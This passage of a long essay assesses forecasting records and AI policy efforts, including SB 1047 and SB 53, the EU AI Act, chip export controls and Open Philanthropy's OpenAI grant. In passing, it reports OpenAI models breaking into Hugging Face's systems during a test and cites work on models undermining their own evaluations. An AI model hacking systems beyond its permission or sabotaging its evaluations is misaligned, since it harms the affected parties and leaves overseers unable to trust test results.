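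A second review would be worthwhile. In March 2022, 1,448 predictions had not yet come due. Only about 370 of all the predictions had horizons of four years or more, so at least 1,000 of those 1,448 should have come due by March 2026. That is considerably more than Prieto had, and many of them would have been made just before AI policy became a major political issue.

### GiveWell's forecasts

GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (November 2024) describes a similar exercise with a smaller sample. It covers 198 forecasts with known outcomes, out of 660 that GiveWell's researchers made between 2021 and 2023. Events they thought unlikely happened slightly more often than they predicted, and events they thought likely happened slightly less often. For example, forecasts between 10% and 20% averaged 17%, and 25% of those events happened. GiveWell called its score reasonable but didn't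 publish a Brier score, so its accuracy can't be compared directly with Open Philanthropy's.

Both organisations' forecasts were therefore a little too extreme, which forecasters could mostly correct by moving their highest and lowest probabilities towards 50%.

GiveWell thought the more useful lesson was that both its staff and the groups it funds are often too optimistic about how long things take. In January 2022 it funded a programme that provides chlorine dispensers for drinking water. It gave a 60% chance that, by April 2023, its best estimate of the programme's cost-effectiveness would be at least six to eight times that of giving people cash. By then, GiveWell had not updated the estimate because it didn't have enough new data. The bodies writing standards for the EU's AI Act also underestimated how long their work would take.

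The chlorine forecast was closer to a prediction about impact than most of Open Philanthropy's examples. But it was a prediction of what GiveWell itself would later estimate, so it could come true even if the estimate was wrong. GiveWell can at least base such estimates on data about how many people use chlorinated water, whereas a funder of AI policy has no comparable data.

GiveWell has been more open to outside checks. It publishes forecasts on its grant pages, and in 2024 it posted some on the forecasting site Metaculus, where commenters could win a share of $2,250 for useful criticism. Separately, in March 2025, GiveWell (2025) collected forecasts from 11 outside experts, 25 professional forecasters and its own staff. It also planned to repeat its review every year and to compare the results of past grants with its expectations.

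### The board seat at OpenAI

Open Philanthropy published detailed reasoning but no probabilities for one of its most important AI grants. In March 2017 it recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. In return, Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and would oversee its safety and governance work with another director. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership", more than on what the money would buy.

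Open Philanthropy expected OpenAI to be extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years. It considered OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned" with it, though it said it would not be surprised by future disagreements. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Those ties gave Open Philanthropy unusually good information about OpenAI but made it harder to judge OpenAI impartially.

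Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. He assumed that OpenAI didn't need the money and argued that it was mainly getting an endorsement. That assumption now looks doubtful, because OpenAI had raised only $130 million of its $1 billion goal by 2019, according to an interview on its structure by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. The grant may therefore have been almost a quarter of the total.

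Because donations fell short, OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 to attract investors, with the non-profit's board still in charge. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after his wife helped found Anthropic. He endorsed Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, as a replacement. In November 2023 the board, including Toner, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat.

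The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not keep him out. By 2023 employees held valuable stakes in the company and Microsoft had invested billions, so both had strong reasons to resist. Open Philanthropy's follow-up questions in 2017 covered whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did and whether OpenAI was still a leading developer, but not whether the board would keep real control if OpenAI needed far more money than donors would give. An expensive research organisation's need for investors was easier to foresee than the events of November 2023, which nobody could have been expected to predict.

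OpenAI later planned to end the non-profit's control of its business, then dropped that part of the plan. Over a year and a half of investigation and negotiation, California's Attorney General won concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept a stake of about 26%. Bracy (2026) explains in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that a special share lets the Foundation control the company's board even if it sells that stake. But nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026. The Foundation's remaining control probably owes more to state officials' power over charities than to the 2017 grant.

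Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and is one of the two directors who sit only on that board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

It is possible to imagine the forecasts Open Philanthropy could have published with the grant.

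| Question for 2017 | Answer |
|---|---|
| Will OpenAI be a leading AI developer in 2022? | Yes |
| Will OpenAI still have no for-profit arm in 2022? | No |
| Will Karnofsky or a successor he endorsed be on the board at the end of 2023? | No |
| Will Karnofsky's presence change an important decision about safety? | Only insiders could know |
| Will the grant reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe? | Nobody can observe this |

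The most important questions are the hardest to score. In a January 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Karnofsky said that taking part in OpenAI's early decisions had brought important benefits, and he did not consider the grant one of the worse ones. He agreed that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare, but thought OpenAI had also set good precedents and cared more about the risks than another company in its place probably would have. Critics think OpenAI did more harm than good by speeding up AI. If they are right, the grant may have backfired because OpenAI became very important, which was Open Philanthropy's most accurate expectation.

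Even perfectly calibrated milestone forecasts would not have settled that dispute. Forecasts about strategy could have helped. If Open Philanthropy had put a low probability on OpenAI remaining a pure non-profit, it would have had to consider what a board seat would be worth after the change. Coefficient Giving could make its record much more informative by adding questions about strategy, asking outsiders to score a random sample of forecasts, and publishing a separate score for AI policy. It should already have most of the data for the AI policy score.

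## What forecasting tournaments and expert panels show

Open Philanthropy's staff mostly forecast how their own grants would turn out. In tournaments and expert panels, larger groups forecast broader questions, including how fast AI will advance, whether governments will adopt a policy and what the policy would achieve. Scored forecasts are fairly common for AI progress but rare for AI laws. Nobody seems to have scored a forecast of how much an AI safety policy reduced risk, which is the kind of forecast advocates need most.

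### How fast AI will advance

Between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They included experts on particular dangers and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The participants answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers.

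The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall and that both underestimated AI. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, an exam in many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
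| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Anyone who underestimated how quickly language models would improve after 2022 would probably have got all four forecasts wrong, so these are not independent mistakes. The forecasters were not sceptical about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields, so they were more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

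Both groups easily beat educated members of the public. But the typical forecaster did no better than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still did not beat the rule that extends the trend.

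The Forecasting Research Institute has since started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry staff, superforecasters and the public. Few of its forecasts can be checked yet, but the early results also suggest that forecasters underestimate AI progress. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI model would solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems, and that earlier models had already solved three between them, so the improvement was smaller than it looked.

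In spring 2026, panellists predicted the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Task length was measured by the time a human expert would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a length of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, leaving more than seven months for a better model to pass the forecasts.

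Other forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for 2025 was about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more, including one where it was slightly too high. An analysis of 64 older questions, cited in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) by Prieto, found weak signs that forecasters had expected too much progress. It therefore seems sensible to expect somewhat faster progress than a panel predicts, but not to assume that this will always happen.

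The one large error in Epoch's results was on Cybench, a hacking test, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. This matters for policy because AI's hacking ability led the US government to intervene in June 2026.

### The misreported LEAP question

LEAP's expert panellists predicted what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of AI progress. In the "rapid" scenario, AI could write prize-worthy novels and finish years of research in days or weeks. The average expert's answer was 23%. When the Institute first reported the results in November 2025, it described this as a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, although the panellists had answered a different question.

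These can have very different answers, as titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, explained. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The expected share is then:

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36

This expert should answer 36%. On the same assumptions, an expert who answered 23% would believe rapid progress had only about a 4% chance.

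The Institute corrected its wording after titotal and another forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, raised the problem. It defended the question itself, because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes. This is a reasonable defence, but at least one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question, and nobody knows how many others did. titotal suggested asking for the probability directly and adding a second question that could be scored. The mistake affected one of the 18 questions, but probably the one that interested readers most.

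In a later survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists directly for the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress scenarios for 2030. The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress.

### Whether a government will adopt a policy

Public forecasting sites have resolved at least eight questions about whether governments would adopt AI rules. These cover only six separate outcomes, because two questions were about SB 1047 and two were about a US federal law in 2025. The EU's AI Act regulated general-purpose models and New York's RAISE Act became law, but the other four outcomes did not happen. SB 1047 failed, Congress passed no law regulating AI development in 2025, Congress did not override state AI laws by July 2025, and the US government set no legal limits on large training runs before 2025.

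The final forecasts on these questions are nearly useless as evidence of foresight, despite their high accuracy, because they were recorded so late. Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) ended with a 1% chance that the bill would become law, but forecasting stayed open until the day after Newsom's veto. Forecasters on the same site finished at 99% on *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models*, which resolved in July 2024, almost two months after EU governments had given the Act their final approval. The 1% forecast in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation* was also the last one before the question closed.

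Scoring forecasters fairly requires forecasts made well before the decision, and several exist for SB 1047. Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, gave a 75% chance of a veto before it happened (*Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047*). Members of the AI safety movement had debated the odds in the forum thread *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, when they stood at about 50%. The person who started the thread was puzzled because California governors veto only about 15% of bills.

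| Estimated chance of a veto | Source of the estimate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | Base rate for all bills | 0.72 |
| 50% | Market odds during the debate | 0.25 |
| 60% | One commenter | 0.16 |
| 75% | Market odds in a snapshot before the veto | 0.06 |
| 80% | Another commenter | 0.04 |

The commenter who said 80% thought the base rate hardly applied, because the bill was unusually controversial and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, had taken the rare step of denouncing it. Newsom also had national ambitions and reasons not to anger technology companies. The commenter who said 60% was betting on a veto largely as an "emotional hedge", so that they would at least make money if the result disappointed them. Bets like that can move a market's odds away from what its traders believe.

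One good forecast on one bill is weak evidence of anyone's general skill. A forecast's score also depends heavily on when it was made. On Good Judgment Open's *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)* (2025), the crowd's estimate of the probability that the RAISE Act would become law rose from about 31% to 59% in one day. Hochul signed the bill that December, so the earlier estimate scores 0.47 and the later one 0.17, where lower is better. Metaculus reduces this problem by also scoring forecasts at a time fixed in advance, which for SB 1047 was seven weeks before the veto. Collecting those scores for every question about an AI law would give a much better measure of skill than the final forecasts do.

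Predicting that a bill will pass is also different from predicting that its substance will survive. After Hochul demanded changes to the RAISE Act, traders on Manifold's *Status of the RAISE Act in New York on January 1, 2026* were unsure whether it was still the same bill. The person who ran the market gave both versions to Claude and ChatGPT, and both answered that the bill had become law. A trader could therefore win by betting that the act would become law, even though it had lost its ban on releasing certain dangerous models.

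The federal intervention of June 2026 raised a similar problem. In a LEAP survey that closed on 10 June, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert gave 25% by 2028. The export-control order against two Anthropic models came two days after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that the order did not count because Anthropic had already released the models, so a forecaster who had expected no such intervention for years would not have lost any points.

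Half a year earlier, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's crowd had given an 11% chance that the government would impose new export controls explicitly aimed at frontier AI development by the end of July 2026, according to its *Forecasted Questions*. Whether the order to Anthropic met that description depends on the question's exact wording, but the forecast suggests few people expected the government to use export controls this way.

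### What a policy will achieve

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters on whether safeguards could reduce the danger of AI-assisted biological attacks. The median expert estimated a 0.3% chance each year of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. It fell to 0.4% if governments also required companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and developers kept such models closed and protected them against attempts to get around their restrictions.

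The experts therefore expected the safeguards to remove more than 90% of the added risk. This forecast has not been tested, and it may never be tested well. Ten years without such an epidemic would be only weak evidence that the safeguards had worked, because the chance of that is 86% even if the yearly risk is 1.5%, compared with 96% if it is 0.4%.

Most of the experts had expected AI to reach the virologists' level only after 2030, but tests indicated that a model released in April 2025 had already reached it. This timing error doesn't show that they were wrong about the safeguards. A larger problem is that the 0.4% estimate assumes closed models, and by 2026 a leading Chinese open model was only a few months behind American ones on biology. Screening DNA orders could still help, but present protection is weaker than the estimate assumes.

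Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public to forecast how much each of six policies would change US economic output and the share of people in the workforce. Respondents answered once for the future they expected and once for a future with rapid AI progress. They also said which policies they supported. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining workers for an economy with AI, 37.4% supported a universal basic income and 13.7% supported a job guarantee.

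These forecasts are also untested, and support for a policy is not evidence that it works. But if governments adopt the policies, researchers will be able to check these forecasts more easily than the biological ones. Researchers have already measured the effects of retraining. One study that Karger and colleagues cite found that a US programme for workers displaced by trade shortened unemployment by 1.26 quarters on average and raised total earnings by more than $18,000.

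A forecast about a law usually goes unscored if the law doesn't pass. For example, traders in Manifold's *If passed, will SB 1047 "cover" models/fine-tuned models* could predict whether the bill would cover models from more than ten organisations in 2029, but the market was cancelled after the bill was vetoed. Even when a law passes, such a market doesn't measure its effect. Legislators may be more likely to pass a strict AI law after a serious accident, so traders could correctly expect more accidents if the law passes than if it doesn't, even if the law prevents some of them.

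Experiments avoid this problem, and nudges are a rare case where researchers can compare a policy's predicted and measured effects. A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented, such as a clearer letter or a reminder. *RCTs to Scale* (2022), by the economist Stefano DellaVigna and the public policy researcher Elizabeth Linos, compared nudge experiments in academic journals with 126 trials, covering about 23 million people, by two American teams that design nudges for governments.

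Nudges in the published studies raised the share of people who did what the designers wanted by 8.7 percentage points on average, while those in the government trials raised it by 1.4 points. DellaVigna and Linos attributed most of the gap to journals' preference for striking results, which small studies produce more often by chance. They asked people to predict the average effect in the government trials. Most predicted too large an effect, but people who ran nudge trials professionally were almost exactly right on average.

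The practitioners' accuracy is more relevant to AI policy than the sixfold gap, which shouldn't be used as a correction because AI policy differs from a reminder letter in almost every way. The practitioners had probably learned what to expect by seeing the results of many trials, including disappointing ones. People who work on frontier AI regulation have had no such experience, so their forecasts of its effects are more likely to resemble those of the people who guessed too high.

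### Why skill at one forecast may not carry over

People can forecast AI benchmarks fairly well by extending trends and adjusting them for news, and they learn within months whether they were right. Whether a bill becomes law may depend on one governor's decision, which can't be forecast by extending a trend. Forecasting a law's effect also requires estimating what would have happened without it, which no one can observe.

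Some forecasting skill clearly carries over to new subjects. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical questions, yet in the 2022 tournament they were about as accurate as experts on the experts' own subjects. Habits such as starting from a base rate should help with almost any forecast. But all the scored questions were short-term and had clear answers, while questions about what a safety law will achieve are usually long-term and have no clear answer.

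Two findings suggest that knowing how fast AI will advance is not enough to predict its effects. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect it, and less because they disagreed about how soon such AI would arrive. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with the probability they gave to a long-term catastrophe. Only 38 questions have been scored, so a correlation may still appear when the next group comes due in 2030. For now, a good record of forecasting AI progress is weak evidence that someone's estimate of the danger is right, and weaker evidence that the law they prefer would reduce it.

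Long-range forecasts are especially hard to learn from. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a field with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". For *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy looked for past forecasts that reached at least ten years ahead to see how far funders could rely on them, but he could learn little.

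Many of the old forecasts were too vague to judge, and for others he could not easily find the facts needed to check them. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so he couldn't measure their calibration. He also usually had no simple rule to compare the forecasts with, which made it hard to tell a skilful forecast from an easy one. Someone who predicts in 2026 that no treaty will limit AI by 2036 may well be right, but anyone who always predicts no change would make the same forecast.

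Advocates could avoid some of these problems by forecasting intermediate results. They could predict how many incidents California will count in its first yearly summary in 2027, or what share of DNA orders companies will screen by 2030. Within a few years, the results would show whether advocates understood how a policy would work, though not whether it had prevented a disaster.

### Powerless predictions

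Good forecasts of AI progress have not brought many policy victories. In *Powerless Predictions* (2025), Leicht asked people who work on frontier AI policy, "If you're so smart, why aren't you winning?" He admired their forecasts but thought almost nobody was turning them into political strategy.

Leicht thought advocates should have foreseen in 2023 that governments would have stronger economic reasons to oppose restrictions as AI became more valuable. He blamed this for France's turn away from the international safety summits. He thought they should also have foreseen that laws based on computing power would become less precise as the technology changed, which he believed contributed to the veto of SB 1047. He also listed the partisan backlash and the loss of credibility that he described in his other essays.

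The growing economic stakes and the trouble with compute thresholds follow fairly directly from forecasts of AI progress, but someone who had predicted every benchmark score correctly could still have missed the partisan backlash. Advocates didn't use some of the forecasts they had, and they also lacked good political forecasts, which require different knowledge.

As a remedy, Leicht proposed that each organisation bet on one specific path for AI. A group that expected AI to replace workers before it enabled any catastrophe would build alliances with unions and prepare policies on jobs, so that it was ready for the brief period when politicians wanted its help. A group that expected catastrophic misuse first would prepare for that instead. Some organisations would become nearly irrelevant, but the movement as a whole would be better prepared.

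Events in 2026 support his view that political opportunities appear suddenly, since one model's ability to hack changed the policy of an administration that had opposed regulation. They also show how hard it is to choose the right bet. An organisation that relied on the median forecasts for 2025 would have underestimated AI's progress at hacking more than its progress in any other area in Epoch's results.

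The plan also depends on funders supporting several organisations whose bets may look wrong for years. Leicht was confident that enough funders would do so, but at about the time he wrote, the Center for AI Policy was running out of money. The Center had bet that Congress might act after a disaster, and that bet had not yet had time to succeed.

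## Why efforts fell short, and what the successes share

Few advocates recorded forecasts precise enough to show where their reasoning went wrong. The six AI cases provide indirect evidence of this, because each measure fell short at an identifiable stage between being proposed and making the world safer.

| Case | What supporters expected | Where it fell short | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
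| New York City's hiring law | Published audits would push employers towards fairer tools | Substance, then enforcement | A few dozen published audit reports; some employers dropped the tools |
| Voluntary commitments | Companies would add safeguards or stop at set levels of capability, and rivals would follow | Substance: Anthropic dropped its promise to pause | Protections against biological misuse; published frameworks; a short pause at OpenAI |
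| California's frontier laws | Binding safety duties and early warning of incidents | Adoption (SB 1047), then substance (SB 53) | Enforceable safety frameworks, which two other states also adopted |
| EU AI Act | Safe AI in Europe and a global standard | Enforcement, which legislators partly postponed | Binding duties for general-purpose models, with large fines available |
| Chip export controls | Fewer chips in China, and therefore weaker models | Effect: Chinese models are only months behind | A very large American lead in computing capacity |
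| US federal campaign | Binding duties on developers, or a halt | Adoption | A government testing institute; officials with some experience of intervening |

Getting adopted was the main obstacle only for SB 1047 and the federal campaign. The other measures took effect but were later weakened, went largely unenforced, or achieved less than their supporters expected. Nobody has shown that any of the six reduced the harm its supporters feared.

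This pattern may be normal. *Successful Failure in Public Policy Work* (Andrews, 2021) found that the most common result in a large sample of policies was what Andrews calls "successful failure", in which a policy delivers enough short-term products to look promising but makes no lasting difference to the problem. Andrews disputes the common belief that policies often fail outright, but considers successful failure worse because the people responsible can take credit for having nearly succeeded. New York's bias audits fit the description well. It is too early to say whether California's safety frameworks do.

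### Too many agreements

The best-known explanation of such disappointments comes from a study of a federal agency's attempt to create jobs in Oakland, California, in the 1960s. In *Implementation* (3rd ed., 1984), Pressman and Wildavsky argued that the programme needed so many separate agreements that it would probably have failed even if nearly everyone had supported it. If 70 agreements each independently had a 95% chance of being reached, the chance of reaching all of them would be about 3% (0.95^70).

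Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that agreements are rarely independent and that officials who fail to get one can try again. They can also bundle many agreements into a few packages, use each agreement to make the next more likely, or narrow the policy so that it needs fewer. The last two rows below use invented figures to show how much such tactics can help.

| Assumption | Chance of complete success |
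|---|---|
| 70 agreements, 95% each | 3% |
| 70 agreements, 99% each | 49% |
| 70 agreements, 95% each, with one retry if needed | 84% |
| The same agreements in ten packages, 95% each | 60% |

In *Improbable Implementation*, Ernest Alexander (1989) concluded that the original result depended on its assumptions, that the probabilities had no empirical basis and that the model fitted only one special case. Hupe (2011) noted in *The thesis of incongruent implementation* that the idea was still common among policymakers, although researchers had hardly investigated it since Bowen's critique.

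California's experience supports Bowen. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed a second attempt, SB 53, a year later. SB 53 passed partly because legislators cut it down, and the cuts probably removed OpenAI's duty to report the Hugging Face hack. Senator Wiener has called the law's failure to cover the hack a mistake (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Cutting down a policy can therefore help it pass but make it less effective.

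A single cause can also delay many of the agreements that an effort needs. Suppose each of the EU's 27 governments had an independent 95% chance of naming its contact point for enforcing the AI Act on time. The chance that all 27 would do so was 25%, but on average about 26 would. Seven months after the deadline, only eight had named one. The other 19 probably shared a reason for delay, such as the late technical standards.

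The number of agreements a measure needs seems to matter less than whether somebody with a veto has a reason to use it. Newsom alone stopped SB 1047, and Trump alone revoked Biden's executive order. Measures that need few agreements are also easy to reverse. Biden's order lasted less than 15 months, the chip rules changed direction repeatedly, and the controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days.

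### Acting too early or too late

In 1980 David Collingridge described a dilemma about when to control a technology. Early on, governments can still change its course but don't know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, people depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) adds the "pacing problem", that legal institutions can't keep up with technological change.

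The early half of the dilemma fits the cases well. Opponents could call the concerns behind SB 1047 hypothetical in 2024 because no model had yet broken into another company's systems. The European Commission's 2021 first draft of the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which became a main concern two years later.

The late half fits less well so far. By the summer of 2026 AI was far more valuable than in 2023, yet US officials got two frontier models taken offline within days of their release, and OpenAI held back its largest training run. Clear evidence of danger made quick action possible even though the technology was already in wide use. Leicht may still be right that lasting restrictions have become harder to win, since the June order was short-lived and Congress passed nothing.

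Collingridge also assumed that the effects of a technology eventually become clear. Anthropic's ambiguous tests suggest that with AI they may not, at least not before the next model arrives. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) classes most current failures of AI governance as ones that better design, funding or enforcement could fix. The exceptions include cases where models undermine their own evaluations, because regulators then can't trust the results however many staff they have. The paper also argues that no institution can make AI capabilities countable the way nuclear material is. This fits the experience with export controls, where researchers can estimate the effect on chips fairly well but not the effect on models.

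### Capture by the industry

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation often serves the companies it covers. A company with billions of dollars at stake has a much stronger reason to influence a rule than any one member of the public does. Carvão and colleagues point out that such capture can happen without corruption, because officials may depend on a company's expertise or move between jobs in government and industry.

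Industry had influence in several of the cases. Employers' groups lobbied for the narrow definition in New York City's rules, and many industry experts sit on the committees that write the EU's technical standards. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened SB 53 after technology companies lobbied them.

But capture can't be the whole explanation, because the industry did not always get what it wanted. Nvidia lost access to a market that its chief executive valued at $50 billion, Congress did not override state AI laws, and Anthropic had to withdraw two models. Capture also does little to explain weak enforcement in New York City, where the enforcing department had no extra money and little expertise.

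AI companies also disagree with each other. Anthropic supported SB 53 because the bill would put in place standards the company already followed, according to IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*. The Chamber of Progress, a technology lobbying group, said the bill's "sweeping restrictions" would chill entrepreneurship. Stigler's theory can explain Anthropic's support too, since a company loses little from a rule it already meets, and the rule may burden its rivals. However, a company that sincerely wanted safer AI would also have supported the bill, so Anthropic's support is poor evidence for either explanation.

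### Measures that become targets

Goodhart's law applies to regulation as well as to forecasting. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that companies learn to satisfy a rule's categories while the harm the rule was meant to prevent continues or grows. The clearest example among the six cases is Nvidia's H800 chip, which technically complied with the 2022 export rules but was still useful for training large models.

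New York's audits are a more doubtful example. Nearly all the impact ratios in the Cornell study were above the 0.8 threshold, yet people in the audit industry told researchers that many, and perhaps most, tools on the market fall below it. Gerchick and colleagues describe one possible cause, "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor selects the data or model that gives the best-looking result. A simpler explanation is that employers with bad results did not post them. *Null Compliance* also cites research that found companies and outside auditors fabricating air pollution data, but nobody has shown that New York's audits were fabricated.

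Thresholds create a similar temptation. Brookings reports that some observers worry developers will keep their training runs just below SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations, or arrange their business to keep revenue under $500 million. The leading companies are unlikely to do this, because they have too much to gain from larger models and higher revenue.

Advocates can make the same mistake when they measure their own success by counting policies written and training delivered instead of results, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls the "measurement trap". The number of AI companies with a safety framework is one such count. A more demanding test is whether a policy's requirements appear in the documents that govern decisions. In one study that Gaikwad and colleagues cite, only nine of 407 AI-related federal funding opportunities contained explicit AI safeguards.

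### Activity outside a rule's scope

A rule can also move an activity without reducing it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) predicts that companies will respond to national AI laws by shifting work to places with weaker rules (regulatory arbitrage). There is little evidence of this in California so far. There is more from the export controls, since China made up for part of its losses by renting and smuggling.

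More often, the activity stayed where it was and the rule didn't cover it. A New York employer could avoid the audit requirement by giving a program's score slightly less weight. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test that, according to state officials, California's reporting duty did not cover. The EU's AI Act may not have covered it either. OpenAI had not moved the test to avoid either law. Someone who had asked in advance what a near miss would look like might have found these gaps.

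Displacement can count as a success. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some New York employers avoided hiring software altogether, although the city had taken no enforcement action and only about 25 companies had filed audits. Nobody has checked whether applicants benefited.

### Whether some interventions do net harm

Some critics argue that governance can make things worse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists eight ways this can happen. For example, fixed compliance costs can hurt small firms most, and severe penalties combined with unclear rules can make companies abandon uses that the regulator would have allowed. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that an organisation can add formal oversight of AI while losing real control over it, especially in regulated industries such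 as banking that depend on opaque systems from outside suppliers. New York employers also depended on suppliers whose tools they could not inspect, but there is no evidence that the law made this worse.

A more serious fear about frontier AI is that safety efforts speed up the race to build it. Critics have made versions of this criticism of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, the founding of Anthropic and the export controls. Another is that safety rules concentrate power in the few companies that can afford to comply, or in officials who can block a model without published criteria.

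A common reply is that inaction carries the same uncertainty. Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, so nobody can show that it would be safer. This is a good answer to someone who treats doing nothing as the safe choice, but some interventions are still better bets than others. Suppose a measure has a 10% chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe and a 5% chance of raising it. Leaving other downsides aside, it is worth trying only if the possible increase is less than twice the possible reduction.

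A disclosure law probably passes this test. The worst it is likely to do is waste money and give false reassurance, and legislators can repeal it. Founding another frontier company is much riskier, because the company could speed up AI progress considerably and nobody could undo that. Export controls fall in between. A government can lift them, but China would keep the chip industry it had built in response.

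### What the partial successes share

Advocates have mostly won measures that place little burden on powerful opponents, as Zeckhauser (1981) would predict. In *Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption*, Zeckhauser argued that a policy's chance of adoption depends on who gains, who loses and by how much. He examined ten pieces of environmental legislation to see how legislators had spread the gains and losses, for example by phasing rules in or attaching them to other bills.

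SB 53 is the best example from the AI cases. Wiener shifted his focus from liability to transparency, which Helen Toner called "one of the AI policy ideas with the most consensus behind it", according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. Major companies already claimed to do much of what the law requires. Legislators also had a text to work from. Wiener could adapt an existing bill to the recommendations of Newsom's working group, and New York and Illinois could then use California's text.

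Having a text ready also helped the European Commission. The Code of Practice let it keep to its timetable for general-purpose models, while the high-risk rules were delayed. US officials had a testing institute when Mythos appeared but no law specifying when to block a model, so they improvised with export controls.

The features that make a measure easy to adopt also tend to reduce its counterfactual impact. Advocates who choose only easy-to-adopt measures will win often but may have little effect on risk.

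The evidence is mixed on how much low cost matters. The export controls were expensive for Nvidia, and OpenAI's pause was expensive for OpenAI, yet both happened. In each case, the decision-makers saw an immediate threat, either to national security or to their own company. Low cost probably matters most when the government is not already convinced of the danger.

Phasing in a duty makes people more willing to accept it but gives them more time to remove it. Long transition periods may have helped the EU pass the AI Act, but they also gave companies time to win a postponement. California's legislators removed independent audits from SB 53 even though a draft had delayed them until 2030, and Anthropic dropped its most demanding promises before they came due. An advocate should therefore expect a duty that starts in three years to be considerably weaker by then.

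### Finding errors sooner

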